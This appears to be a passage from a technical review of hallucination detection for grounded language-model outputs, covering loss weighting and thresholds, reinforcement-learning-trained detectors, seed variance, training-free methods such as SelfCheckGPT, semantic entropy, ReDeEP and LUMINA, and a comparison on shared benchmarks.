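Hallucinated tokens are rare, so a token classifier learns a low starting probability and needs strong evidence to flag a token. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) converted RAGTruth's marks into labels for 2.3 million tokens and counted 13,277 continuous hallucinated spans, with a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4. About 5.4% of the tokens are therefore hallucinated. A model that learned only this average would give every token a probability of 0.054 and, with a threshold of 0.5, never flag anything.

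Hallucinated tokens also cluster. The chance that a token is hallucinated is 90% if the previous one was, and 0.6% if it wasn't. A classifier that reads the whole sequence can use this pattern, since one clearly wrong word is evidence that its neighbours are hallucinated too.

Developers can shift the balance by weighting the loss. Suppose that the loss on each hallucinated token counts w times. For tokens whose true chance of being hallucinated is q, the probability that minimises the weighted loss is

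p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

This exceeds 0.5 whenever q is greater than 1/(1 + w). So for an ideal classifier, weighting the rare class by w has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1/(1 + w). If the weight made the two classes count equally, w would be about 17.5, and the detector would flag any token with more than a 5.4% chance of being hallucinated. Recall would be very high, but most of the flags would probably be wrong.

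The best threshold for F1 lies between these extremes. Pooled F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged tokens, divided by the number of flagged tokens plus the number of labelled tokens. Flagging one more token that has a probability q of being hallucinated adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2q is greater than the current F1. A detector therefore gets its highest F1 by flagging every token whose probability of being hallucinated is more than half of that highest F1.

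For a detector with an F1 of about 59%, such as LettuceDetect-large, the best threshold would therefore be near 0.3. A weight of about 2.4 with the threshold left at 0.5 would have the same effect. Kovács and Recski used 0.5 and describe no weighting, which is consistent with the detector's precision being eleven points above its recall. A lower threshold might well raise its F1. However, the calculation assumes that 30% of tokens with a score of 0.3 are hallucinated, and trained networks are often overconfident.

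Choosing the threshold on held-out responses avoids that assumption. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) sets aside 1,000 of RAGTruth's training responses for this purpose and another 800 for development. Those responses are all answers or summaries, because the method leaves out business descriptions.

Generative detectors have no explicit threshold, but training still sets their balance between precision and recall. When a detector starts its list of hallucinated phrases, it either writes a phrase or closes the list. This first choice is close to a judgement on the whole response, and 43% of RAGTruth's responses contain hallucinations. At least for this first step, then, positive examples are not extremely rare, as they are for token classifiers. Developers can change the balance through the mix of training examples. Su and colleagues, for instance,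 gave hallucinated responses extra weight so that responses with and without hallucinations counted equally in training.

### Training a detector to reason with an F1 reward

Supervised training teaches a generative detector to reproduce the annotators' list of spans word for word. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. It also allows the model to write out its reasoning before giving the list, without anyone having to write examples of that reasoning.

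Su and colleagues took this approach with Qwen2.5, an open model, in sizes of 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each training response the model makes 16 attempts. Each attempt earns a reward r, which is its F1 on that response (1 for a clean response left unmarked). Each reward then becomes an "advantage" by comparison with the other attempts on the same response:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

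Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

An invented example with four attempts at each of two responses shows why this plain F1 reward favours marking nothing. The last column shows Su and colleagues' correction, class-aware policy optimization (CAPO), which multiplies every advantage on a clean response by 0.5, a factor they chose on validation data.

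| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | With CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean response, marks nothing (two attempts) | 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Clean response, marks a phrase (two attempts) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Hallucinated response, marks nothing (one attempt) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Hallucinated response, marks the wrong phrase (two attempts) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Hallucinated response, marks part of the right phrase (one attempt) | 0.6 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

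The three attempts that mark nothing have an average advantage of +0.47, and the five that mark something average −0.29. CAPO shrinks these averages to +0.14 and −0.09. Su and colleagues also found that, in the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, attempts that marked nothing had the higher average advantage on all three tasks.

Lowering the reward for a correct empty list has no effect here, although it looks like a simpler solution. If the reward for the two empty lists in the table fell from 1 to 0.1, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore also tried a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a correct empty list, precision was 64.1% and recall 45.8%. With a reward of 0.1, precision fell to 53.6% and recall rose to 52.3%. (Their text describes the opposite effect,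 but their figures are clear.) In this version, changing the reward trades precision against recall, much as changing a threshold would.

The next table shows how the plain reward and CAPO affected precision and recall. Its two halves are not comparable, because Su and colleagues' figures are averages of the three task scores, while those from Dong and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B, are pooled over all tasks.

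| Span level (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Su and colleagues, 7 billion parameters* | | | |
| Before training, with reasoning | 26.2 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Plain F1 reward | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| *Dong and colleagues, 4 billion parameters* | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| Plain F1 reward | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
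| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

The tendency to mark nothing is fairly mild. In Su and colleagues' experiment, recall fell gradually during training with the plain reward, but it ended almost four times as high as before training and level with supervised fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues found a clearer drop, with recall almost five points below their fine-tuned model's. In both cases precision rose by around ten points, and F1 improved.

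CAPO recovers recall in both experiments, but it isn't clear that it makes a better detector overall. In Dong and colleagues' test, it gained 3.6 points of recall and lost 4.2 of precision, leaving F1 almost unchanged. In Su and colleagues' test, nearly all the F1 gain came from business descriptions, where F1 rose from 56.3% to 60.4%. F1 on summaries fell slightly, and the 1.4-point gain on answers is well within the variation between runs.

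The model's written reasoning is less orderly than its scores might suggest. In one example from Su and colleagues, a restaurant description mentions "catering services" that the Yelp record does not list. Before training, the model repeated the claim and returned an empty list. After training, it correctly listed the phrase, but its reasoning digressed into a possible typo. Su and colleagues regard this as genuine checking against the record, which seems generous. They also describe a common error the trained model makes when converting opening hours from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock.

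### Adding a teacher

A plain F1 reward gives a detector little to learn from on the hardest examples, because if every attempt scores zero, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. Dong and colleagues' method, SOPO, adds a larger model as a teacher.

When an attempt scores below 0.6, there is a 60% chance that the teacher gives feedback. The teacher has the correct spans but is instructed not to reveal them. It points out the first faulty step in the detector's reasoning and asks a leading question, and the detector tries again, for up to six turns. Dong and colleagues average the reward over all turns so that the detector cannot gain by failing on purpose to get a hint. They also cut the reward by 20% of its value for each extra turn. During testing, the detector gets one attempt, without the teacher.

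SOPO raises recall by almost five points over the plain reward without losing precision. Its scores are more even than LettuceDetect-large's, with a precision of 66.4% and a recall of 61.6% on answers, and 67.1% and 65.0% on business descriptions. On summaries, its precision is 70.1% and its recall is 46.2%, so it still misses more than half of the hallucinated text.

Several variants suggest that the form of the hints matters. F1 fell to 61.7% when the teacher could give away facts from the answer. With only the analysis and no question, it was 59.5%, no better than with the plain reward. Dong and colleagues also had the teacher write reasoning for 10,000 training examples in advance and trained the same starting model to imitate it. That detector averaged only 50.1%, so the benefit does not come from copying a stronger model's reasoning.

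At the response level, reinforcement learning raised precision, lowered recall and barely changed F1. SOPO has a precision of 88.0%, a recall of 81.9% and an F1 of 84.8%, against 83.4%, 86.0% and 84.7% for the supervised version. The benefit of reinforcement learning is in locating errors. SOPO takes more compute to run than a token classifier because it writes about 750 tokens of reasoning and output for each response it checks.

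### How large a difference has to be

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training a detector, such as the order of the examples, so changing only the seed gives a different detector. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a detector from Llama 2 7B with the same five seeds they used for their 13-billion-parameter detector. For both sizes they used QLoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added layers and leaving the original model frozen.

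One run at each size failed. The failed 7-billion-parameter detector returned empty output on all 20 examples that Mulakkayala and colleagues inspected, although its training loss had looked normal. The four usable runs of the larger model had a mean response-level F1 of 78.75%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. That mean is nearly the same as the 78.7% that Niu and colleagues reported for their own 13-billion-parameter detector.

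The smaller model averaged 74.83%, almost four points below the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −5.5 to 13.4 points, so the gap is not clear evidence that the larger model is better. The interval is so wide because the smaller model's runs varied much more than the larger model's. Its width implies a standard deviation of about 6 points for the smaller model's runs.

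If scores from a stable recipe have a standard deviation of 0.93 points across seeds, two runs that differ only in their seeds will be more than about 2.6 points apart one time in twenty. LettuceDetect-large's half-point lead over the Llama detector at the response level is therefore too small to show that it is better, as is SOPO's 0.9-point lead over RAG-HAT. RAG-HAT's 4.7-point lead over LettuceDetect-large is more likely to be real. With a recipe as unstable as the 7-billion-parameter one, even a ten-point difference between single runs could be due to chance.

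Precision and recall can vary more between runs than F1, because a run that flags more text gains recall but loses precision. In Su and colleagues' results for the plain reward on answers, the standard deviation across runs was 2.4 points for F1, 7.5 for precision and 4.5 for recall. Comparing detectors on precision or recall therefore requires a wider margin than comparing them on F1.

SOPO has the best published span score on RAGTruth, a pooled character-level F1 of 63.3%. Dong and colleagues ran the trained detector on the test set ten times and got a mean of 63.34%, with a standard deviation of 0.22. It beat the detector trained with the plain reward by 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 6.6. These runs all used one trained copy of each detector, so the interval doesn't account for variation between training seeds. Results with other teachers give some indirect evidence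 that the score was not just a lucky training run. Detectors taught by GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B scored 62.5%, 62.2% and 61.7%, all above the 60.2% for the plain reward.

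## How training-free detectors work: repeated samples, token probabilities and attention

A training-free detector is not trained on labelled hallucinations, so its designers start from an idea about how hallucinations arise. If models invent details when they are unsure of the facts, repeated answers should disagree and the invented words should have low probabilities. If a model's stored knowledge overrides the source, the override should be detectable in the model's internal activity. Each idea also implies which errors the detector will miss and which correct text it will wrongly flag.

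### SelfCheckGPT: testing each sentence against further samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, worked with encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote from memory. They reasoned that a model repeats facts it has learned, whereas invented facts change from one attempt to the next. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model the same prompt again and draw N further responses. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
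2. Compare each sentence of the original response with each sample, using an entailment model (a small model that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another). It outputs one number for entailment, z_e, and one for contradiction, z_c.
3. Turn these into a contradiction score between 0 and 1: exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).
4. Average that score over the N samples. A high average suggests a hallucination.

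The formula in step 3 leaves out the entailment model's third label, "neutral". Suppose a sample never mentions the fact being checked, and the model's outputs are −2 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 4 for neutral. The model then gives "neutral" a probability of 99%, but the formula produces a contradiction score of 0.73.

This matters when samples differ in what they include. The table compares each of three invented sentences from a summary of a road accident with four samples.

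| Sentence in the response | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of injured: two samples contradict it, one repeats it, one omits it | 0.98, 0.96, 0.02, 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Correct age of the driver: one sample repeats it, three omit it | 0.02, 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Wrong date: all four samples repeat it | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches the wrong number, wrongly flags the driver's age and misses the wrong date. Another version of SelfCheckGPT prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. An omission scores the same as a contradiction, so the driver's age would score 0.75. Such false alarms should be common in summaries, because each sample includes different details from the article.

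Some errors are likely to appear in every sample of grounded text too, because a model can misread the source the same way each time. For example, if GPT-4 usually treats an empty field in a business record as a "no", most further samples will repeat the error.

SelfCheckGPT also doesn't compare the response with the source. It compares the response only with the samples, which the source influences through the prompt. Manakul and colleagues tested the alternative by replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. For the version that prompts a language model, the correlation with human scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 53% to 65%. With that change, the method is essentially a prompted judge.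 In grounded generation a source is always available, so sampling is worth the extra computation only if it finds errors that a direct comparison misses.

### Semantic entropy: measuring how far the samples disagree

Semantic entropy also uses repeated samples, but it measures how much they differ from one another in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it for short answers to questions. The detector samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, which it takes to be the case if an entailment model finds that each answer implies the other. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the groups:

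SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of group c. The entropy is 0 if all the answers fall into one group, and rises as the probability spreads over more groups.

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Without the grouping, differences in wording would raise the detector's measure of uncertainty about the answer.

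Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for models that do not reveal probabilities. It uses the share of samples in each group instead. If someone asks the ultrasound question ten times, and six answers give weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures while four give weeks 20 to 32, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or 0.67.

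Semantic entropy is a property of the prompt, not of any one response, so the right and wrong answers both get this score. The score can show that the model answers this question inconsistently, but not which answer is wrong. If all ten samples gave weeks 20 to 32, the entropy would be 0 and the detector would miss the error.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and exclude errors that a model makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on both kinds of error. They asked four open models trivia and science questions without any source, and called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the wrong answer. Scored on whole answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of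 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The second result largely follows from the definition, since the samples agree on every self-consistent error. In larger models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If the same holds for grounded text, which the experiment did not cover, detectors based on disagreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

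False alarms arise when faithful answers differ in detail. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service launched and answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the detector put the answers in separate groups and reported a confabulation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This could group the two dates together, but it might also merge "24 to 30 weeks" with "20 to 32 weeks", which differ only in their numbers.

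The problem is worse for long responses, because ten faithful summaries that each select different facts would form ten groups and give the maximum entropy of log 10, or 2.3. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the questions. This gives every claim its own score and removes most of the variation caused by selecting different facts.

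Their main tests omitted the source passages from the datasets that had them, because recent models made too few errors to study when given the passages. The results therefore provide little evidence about detecting hallucinations in grounded text.

### Token probabilities: looking for words the model found unlikely

Token-probability scores need only one response. Manakul and colleagues use two sentence openings to illustrate why low probabilities might reveal hallucinations. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives most of the probability to "footballer", but after "John Smith is a" it spreads the probability over many professions, and whichever one it writes is likely to be wrong.

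For a sentence of J tokens, where p_j is the probability of the token that the model wrote in position j, two common scores are:

Average = −(1/J) Σ log p_j

Maximum = the largest value of −log p_j

The maximum depends only on the least likely token, so one invented word can raise it even in a long, otherwise predictable sentence. A third score is the entropy at each position, H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over all possible tokens w. It measures how widely the model spread its probability, regardless of which token it wrote.

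Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%. The entropy is 0.15 whichever token it writes, but −log p is 0.03 if it writes the first and 3.9 if random sampling picks the second. A detector that uses token probability can therefore flag an unlikely token that one using entropy would miss.

Both scores reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. If "began", "started" and "opened" would all fit, each gets a modest probability and the detector may flag a correct verb. Rare names cause a similar problem. A five-token sentence that ends in an unusual name from the source might have token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.95, which give an average score of 0.70 and a maximum of 3.0. If a second sentence has the same probabilities, except for a wrong year at 0.7 in place of the 0.05, its scores are only 0.17 and 0.36. Any threshold low enough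 to catch the wrong year also flags the correct name.

Having the source in the prompt should reduce such false alarms, because the model can copy the name. But the first token of a name can still be improbable if the sentence could have continued in many other ways. For the same reason, a correct detail may still look suspicious if most samples omit it.

Token-probability detectors miss errors to which the model gives a high probability. In Tan, Sun and colleagues' experiment, token probability had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, which recur in every sample. This drop follows less directly from how they selected the errors than the result for semantic entropy does. It suggests that the model often gives a high probability to self-consistent errors.

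### ReDeEP: comparing the source's influence with stored knowledge

Low probability does not show where an error came from. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the source's influence on each word from the influence of what the model learned in training.

Each layer of a typical language model updates a token's hidden state in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including the source's. A feed-forward network then transforms the result, and earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what the model has learned. Sun and colleagues proposed that a model given an accurate source hallucinates when the feed-forward networks add too much stored knowledge and information from the source is lost.

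Their external context score measures the first influence. For each attention head, the detector finds the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention while the model writes a token. It averages their hidden states from the last layer, giving e, and compares this average with the last-layer hidden state of the response token, x:

E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The score is the cosine similarity between two vectors, one for the source text that an attention head attended to and one for what the model wrote. It is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so a high score means that the head attended to source text resembling the model's output.

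The parametric knowledge score measures the second influence. The detector takes the hidden state just before and just after a feed-forward layer, and converts each into probabilities for the next word by applying the model's final output step early. It then measures how far the two sets of probabilities, q_before and q_after, are apart:

P = JSD(q_before ‖ q_after)

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "30" a probability of 80% and "32" a probability of 20% before a feed-forward layer, and 30% and 70% after it, the divergence is 0.13.

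The hallucination score of a token is a weighted difference:

Score = α Σ P − β Σ E

The first sum runs over selected feed-forward layers and the second over selected attention heads. With one layer, one head, α = 1 and β = 0.6, a token with P = 0.13 and E = 0.4 scores −0.11, while a token with P = 0.01 and E = 0.8 scores −0.47. The first token is more suspicious because its score is higher. The response's score is the average over all its tokens.

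A second version divides the source and the response into short passages called chunks. For each response chunk, it finds the source chunk that a head attends to most and compares the two using a separate embedding model. This is faster than scoring every token.

Sun and colleagues found some support for their account in RAGTruth's training responses. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average external context score on clean responses than on hallucinated ones. But for hallucinated responses, GPT-4o judged that the attention had reached the relevant part of the source in 77.5% of cases, so checking where the model attends would not be enough to detect hallucinations.

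That finding also suggests that ReDeEP should miss some errors. The wrong range in the ultrasound answer comes straight from the passage, so the attended source tokens probably closely resemble the response, and the external context score should be high. Small embellishments, such as changing "onions" to "cooked onions", should also look well grounded.

The false alarms should differ from those of the sampling methods. A rare name copied from the source gets a high external context score whether or not other samples mention it. A correct paraphrase is harder to score correctly. If a record gives a closing time of 22:00 and the response says "10 p.m.", the model needs stored knowledge to convert the time. The feed-forward layers may then change the prediction a lot, and the attended tokens may match the response less well, which raises the hallucination score of a correct statement.

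Particular heads may not play the same role in every model. Sun and colleagues found that the heads most strongly linked to hallucinations in Llama 2 7B tended to be copying heads, which pass on tokens from earlier in the text. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) did not find this link in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and instead trained a classifier on the scores of all its heads.

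### LUMINA: replacing the source and watching the prediction settle

LUMINA uses almost the same idea as ReDeEP, that hallucinations are likely when a model relies heavily on stored knowledge and little on the source. It measures this differently, with two signals that don't require choosing particular attention heads or layers.

For the first signal, the model reads the response twice, once with the real source and once with unrelated documents. If the source matters for the next word, the predicted probabilities should change. LUMINA measures the change by a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which takes into account how similar the candidate words are. With the default settings in *LUMINA*, the formula simplifies to

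E = ½ ‖μ_real − μ_random‖²

where μ is the average embedding of the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, after scaling each embedding to length 1. In practice LUMINA uses only the 100 most likely words.

Suppose the real source gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and random documents change these to 20% and 80%. If the embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.2, E is 0.39. If the similarity is 0.9, E is only 0.05. A number or name that depends entirely on the source could therefore get a low score if the main alternatives have embeddings similar to its own.

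The second signal tracks how early the model settles on its prediction. At each layer l, the detector reads out the probability f_l of the word that the model finally ranks first, and compares it with that word's final probability, p:

I = Σ l · (1 − min(f_l / p, 1)) / Σ (l / H_l)

Both sums run over all layers except the last, and H_l is the entropy of the prediction at layer l. The numerator is large when the predictions at later layers are still far from the final answer, which LUMINA treats as a sign that the model is adding stored knowledge.

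If a model has three layers before the last and every H_l is 1, the denominator is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. When the ratio f_l / p is 0.5, 1 and 1 at the three layers, the prediction settles early and I is 0.5/6, or 0.08. When the ratios are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, it settles late and I is 4.9/6, or 0.82. The token's hallucination score is λI − (1 − λ)E, with λ set to 0.5, and the response's score is the average over its tokens.

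LUMINA's external signal is a more direct test than ReDeEP's because it measures what happens when the source is missing, while ReDeEP measures only whether attended source text resembles the response. But LUMINA's test is weaker on familiar facts. If an article mentions that Paris is the capital of France, a model would probably write "Paris" with any document in the prompt, so E is low and the detector may flag a statement that the source fully supports.

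LUMINA should also miss errors that come from randomly drawing an unlikely word. E depends on the probabilities before the model picks a word, so it is the same whether the choice is right or wrong. LUMINA also multiplies I by the chosen word's probability divided by that of the most likely word. In the earlier example with probabilities of 97% and 2%, picking the second word multiplies I by about 0.02, so the wrong word gets a lower hallucination score than the right one would have had.

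*LUMINA* reports several statistical checks that its signals measure what they are meant to. For instance, E was higher and I was lower for answers written with retrieved documents than for answers written without them. These checks are sensible, but with more than 65,000 tokens even a small average difference is statistically significant. They do not show that a particular late-settling prediction comes from memory, since converting 22:00 to 10 p.m. might also take many layers.

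Averaging over the response causes further misses. If clean tokens score 0.1, hallucinated tokens score 0.6 and a tenth of a summary is hallucinated, the summary scores only 0.15. When GPT-5 analysed 50 responses that LUMINA missed, it attributed 64% of the misses to generally low scores on summaries, where most of the text stays close to the article. It attributed 24% of 50 false alarms to poor retrieved documents. When the documents don't contain an answer, even a correct reply saying so makes little use of them.

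### Turning the scores into spans

None of these methods outputs a marked span directly. SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, but Manakul and colleagues note that a single sentence can mix accurate and inaccurate information. Flagging the whole sentence therefore limits precision. The median error in RAGTruth is five tokens long. If a detector flags a 25-token sentence containing one error of that length, its recall on that sentence is 100% but its precision is 20%, for a token-level F1 of 33%.

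Semantic entropy can score single claims, but someone still has to match each claim to words in the response, which is difficult if a language model rephrased the claim. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler method that counts how often each token and its near-synonyms occur across repeated samples, and treats rare tokens as suspicious. The count ignores what the token refers to. In the ultrasound example, "32" would also occur in samples that correctly give weeks 20 to 32 for the 3D scan, so the error would look normal.

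Token probabilities, LUMINA and the token version of ReDeEP already score each token, so a threshold can turn the scores into spans. The flagged tokens may not cover the whole error, though. Suppose a model invents a three-token name with probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.99. The first token makes the others easy to predict, so −log p falls from 2.3 to 0.05 and 0.01. A detector that flags only the first token finds a third of the span. Smoothing the scores or extending each flag to the whole phrase could recover the rest, but would also enlarge false alarms.

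Sun and colleagues evaluated their method on whole responses, as did *LUMINA*. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no tests of whether a detector based purely on a model's internal activity could mark the incorrect part of an answer.

### Where labels enter after all

Training-free detectors need labelled responses to set a good threshold, and ReDeEP also uses labels to choose which parts of the model to measure. Sun and colleagues identified the important feed-forward layers partly by how strongly each layer's scores correlated with RAGTruth's hallucination labels. They ranked copying heads from the model's weights alone, but used labelled validation data to decide how many heads and layers to include and how to weight them.

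The chosen settings vary widely. These are for the token version, with α fixed at 1:

| Model and dataset | Attention heads | Feed-forward layers | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 2 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | 3 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Dolly is a second collection of grounded responses. For the same Llama 3 model, the best number of feed-forward layers was 30 on one dataset and 1 on the other. Stored knowledge is unlikely to move between layers when the dataset changes, so these settings probably reflect the dataset as well as the mechanism. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore recommend tuning such methods on one dataset and testing them on another, as with trained detectors.

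ReDeEP uses labels to adjust only a handful of settings, whereas even a simple probe on a model's hidden state usually has thousands of weights to learn. But a user with no labelled data could not reproduce ReDeEP's published results on a new model.

LUMINA needs less tuning. *LUMINA* compares nine values of λ on RAGTruth and finds that 0.5 was best for two models and 0.2 for two others. Using 0.5 throughout lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by less than 0.025. However, the published precision, recall and F1 are biased upwards because they use the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test responses.

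The sampling methods depend on labels in another way, because their entailment models learned from sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Labelling those pairs requires nearly the same judgement that a detector has to make about a response and its source, though the labels don't mark hallucinations.

### Computing costs and access

| Detector | Extra work for each response | What it reads |
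|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 further responses, and 20 comparisons for each sentence | Text |
| Semantic entropy | About 10 further answers, and up to 45 pairs to compare in both directions | Text, plus probabilities in the original version |
| Token probability | None if the service returned the probabilities | Probabilities |
| ReDeEP | One pass through the source and response | Hidden states, attention and model weights |
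| LUMINA | Two passes | Probabilities, hidden states and the output layer's weights |

The passages in Manakul and colleagues' test had eight sentences on average, so SelfCheckGPT had to generate 20 new passages and make about 160 comparisons for each one. Fewer samples may be enough, since using 4 instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human scores for whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. For semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues found that the comparisons take little computation compared with generating the answers, because the entailment model is small and there are usually few groups. Splitting a long response into claims multiplies the computation, since every claim needs its own questions and answers.

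LUMINA takes 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per response on one high-end GPU, compared with 0.72 to 1.17 seconds for ReDeEP. LUMINA passes through the text twice, but it doesn't have to store and search the attention of every layer. LettuceDetect is about 15 to 50 times faster than LUMINA, if the hardware is comparable.

Scoring a closed generator's text with a second model works much better for some metrics than for others. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA 30B instead of GPT-3 itself to compute average token probabilities for GPT-3's passages, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.57 to 0.22. They attribute the drop to the models' different writing styles, since a model can give a low probability to an ordinary phrase that it would have worded differently.

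LUMINA is less affected when the model scoring a response is not the one that wrote it. On RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B detected hallucinations in Llama 3 8B's responses at least as well as Llama 3 8B did. Comparing the scoring model with and without the real source probably cancels out much of the difference in style between the two models. But a score from a different model must reflect how well the source predicts the text, rather than whether the generator relied on its stored knowledge.

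## Direct comparisons on the same responses: where each kind gains recall and loses precision

Researchers have seldom run trained and training-free detectors on the same responses. *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that developers typically test each family separately, on different splits of the data and different generators. Scores from separate tests are hard to compare, because a change in how common hallucinations are can by itself double a detector's precision. In the main exception, Chen and colleagues at Amazon ran a sampling method, a prompted judge and a fine-tuned model on the same benchmarks.

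### The Amazon comparison

Chen and colleagues built the TRIVIA+ benchmark from five existing question-answering datasets, which cover quiz questions, web searches, Wikipedia passages and medical papers. Three models answered each question from its source: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model left unnamed for legal reasons. To collect more hallucinations for the same annotation budget, the researchers kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. Annotators labelled each sentence, and a response counts as hallucinated if any sentence contradicts the source or makes a claim the source doesn't contain. By this definition, 1,123 of the 3,224 responses (35%) are hallucinated.

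They compared three kinds of detector, all at the response level:

- SelfCheckGPT, in the version that compares sentences with an entailment model. It used three samples per response, from GPT-4-mini in one run and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another.
- A prompted judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the source, question and answer, reasons step by step and gives a yes-or-no verdict. One variant adds three examples that the judge had got wrong, and another uses a prompt that Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool rewrote.
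- A trained detector, Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training responses.

The table gives precision and recall, then F1, then the false-alarm rate, which follows from the published figures and the prevalence on each benchmark.

| Response level (%) | RAGTruth answers: precision / recall | F1 | False alarms | TRIVIA+: precision / recall | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
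| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini samples | 20.9 / 93.8 | 34.2 | 77 | 48.6 / 83.5 | 61.4 | 47 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude samples | 21.3 / 91.9 | 34.6 | 73 | 62.9 / 72.8 | 67.5 | 23 |
| Prompted judge | 48.2 / 85.6 | 61.7 | 20 | 60.1 / 82.1 | 69.4 | 29 |
| Judge with three examples | 49.0 / 87.5 | 62.8 | 20 | 58.5 / 84.8 | 69.2 | 32 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 37.3 / 96.3 | 53.8 | 35 | 56.4 / 82.6 | 67.0 | 34 |
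| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 64.4 / 70.0 | 67.1 | 8 | 58.1 / 77.2 | 66.3 | 30 |
| Flagging everything | 17.8 / 100 | 30 | 100 | 34.8 / 100 | 52 | 100 |

On RAGTruth's answers, the fine-tuned model misses 30% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 8% of the clean ones. The judge misses 14% and wrongly flags 20%. Because clean answers outnumber hallucinated ones by more than four to one, the judge's extra false alarms leave its precision 16 points below the fine-tuned model's.

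Some of this difference comes from settings rather than ability. When the prompt tool rewrote the judge's instructions, recall rose to 96% and the false-alarm rate rose to 35%, much as they would if a threshold were lowered. The fine-tuned model does have a threshold, which a user could lower to match the judge's recall if they accepted more false alarms.

### Why the order changes on TRIVIA+

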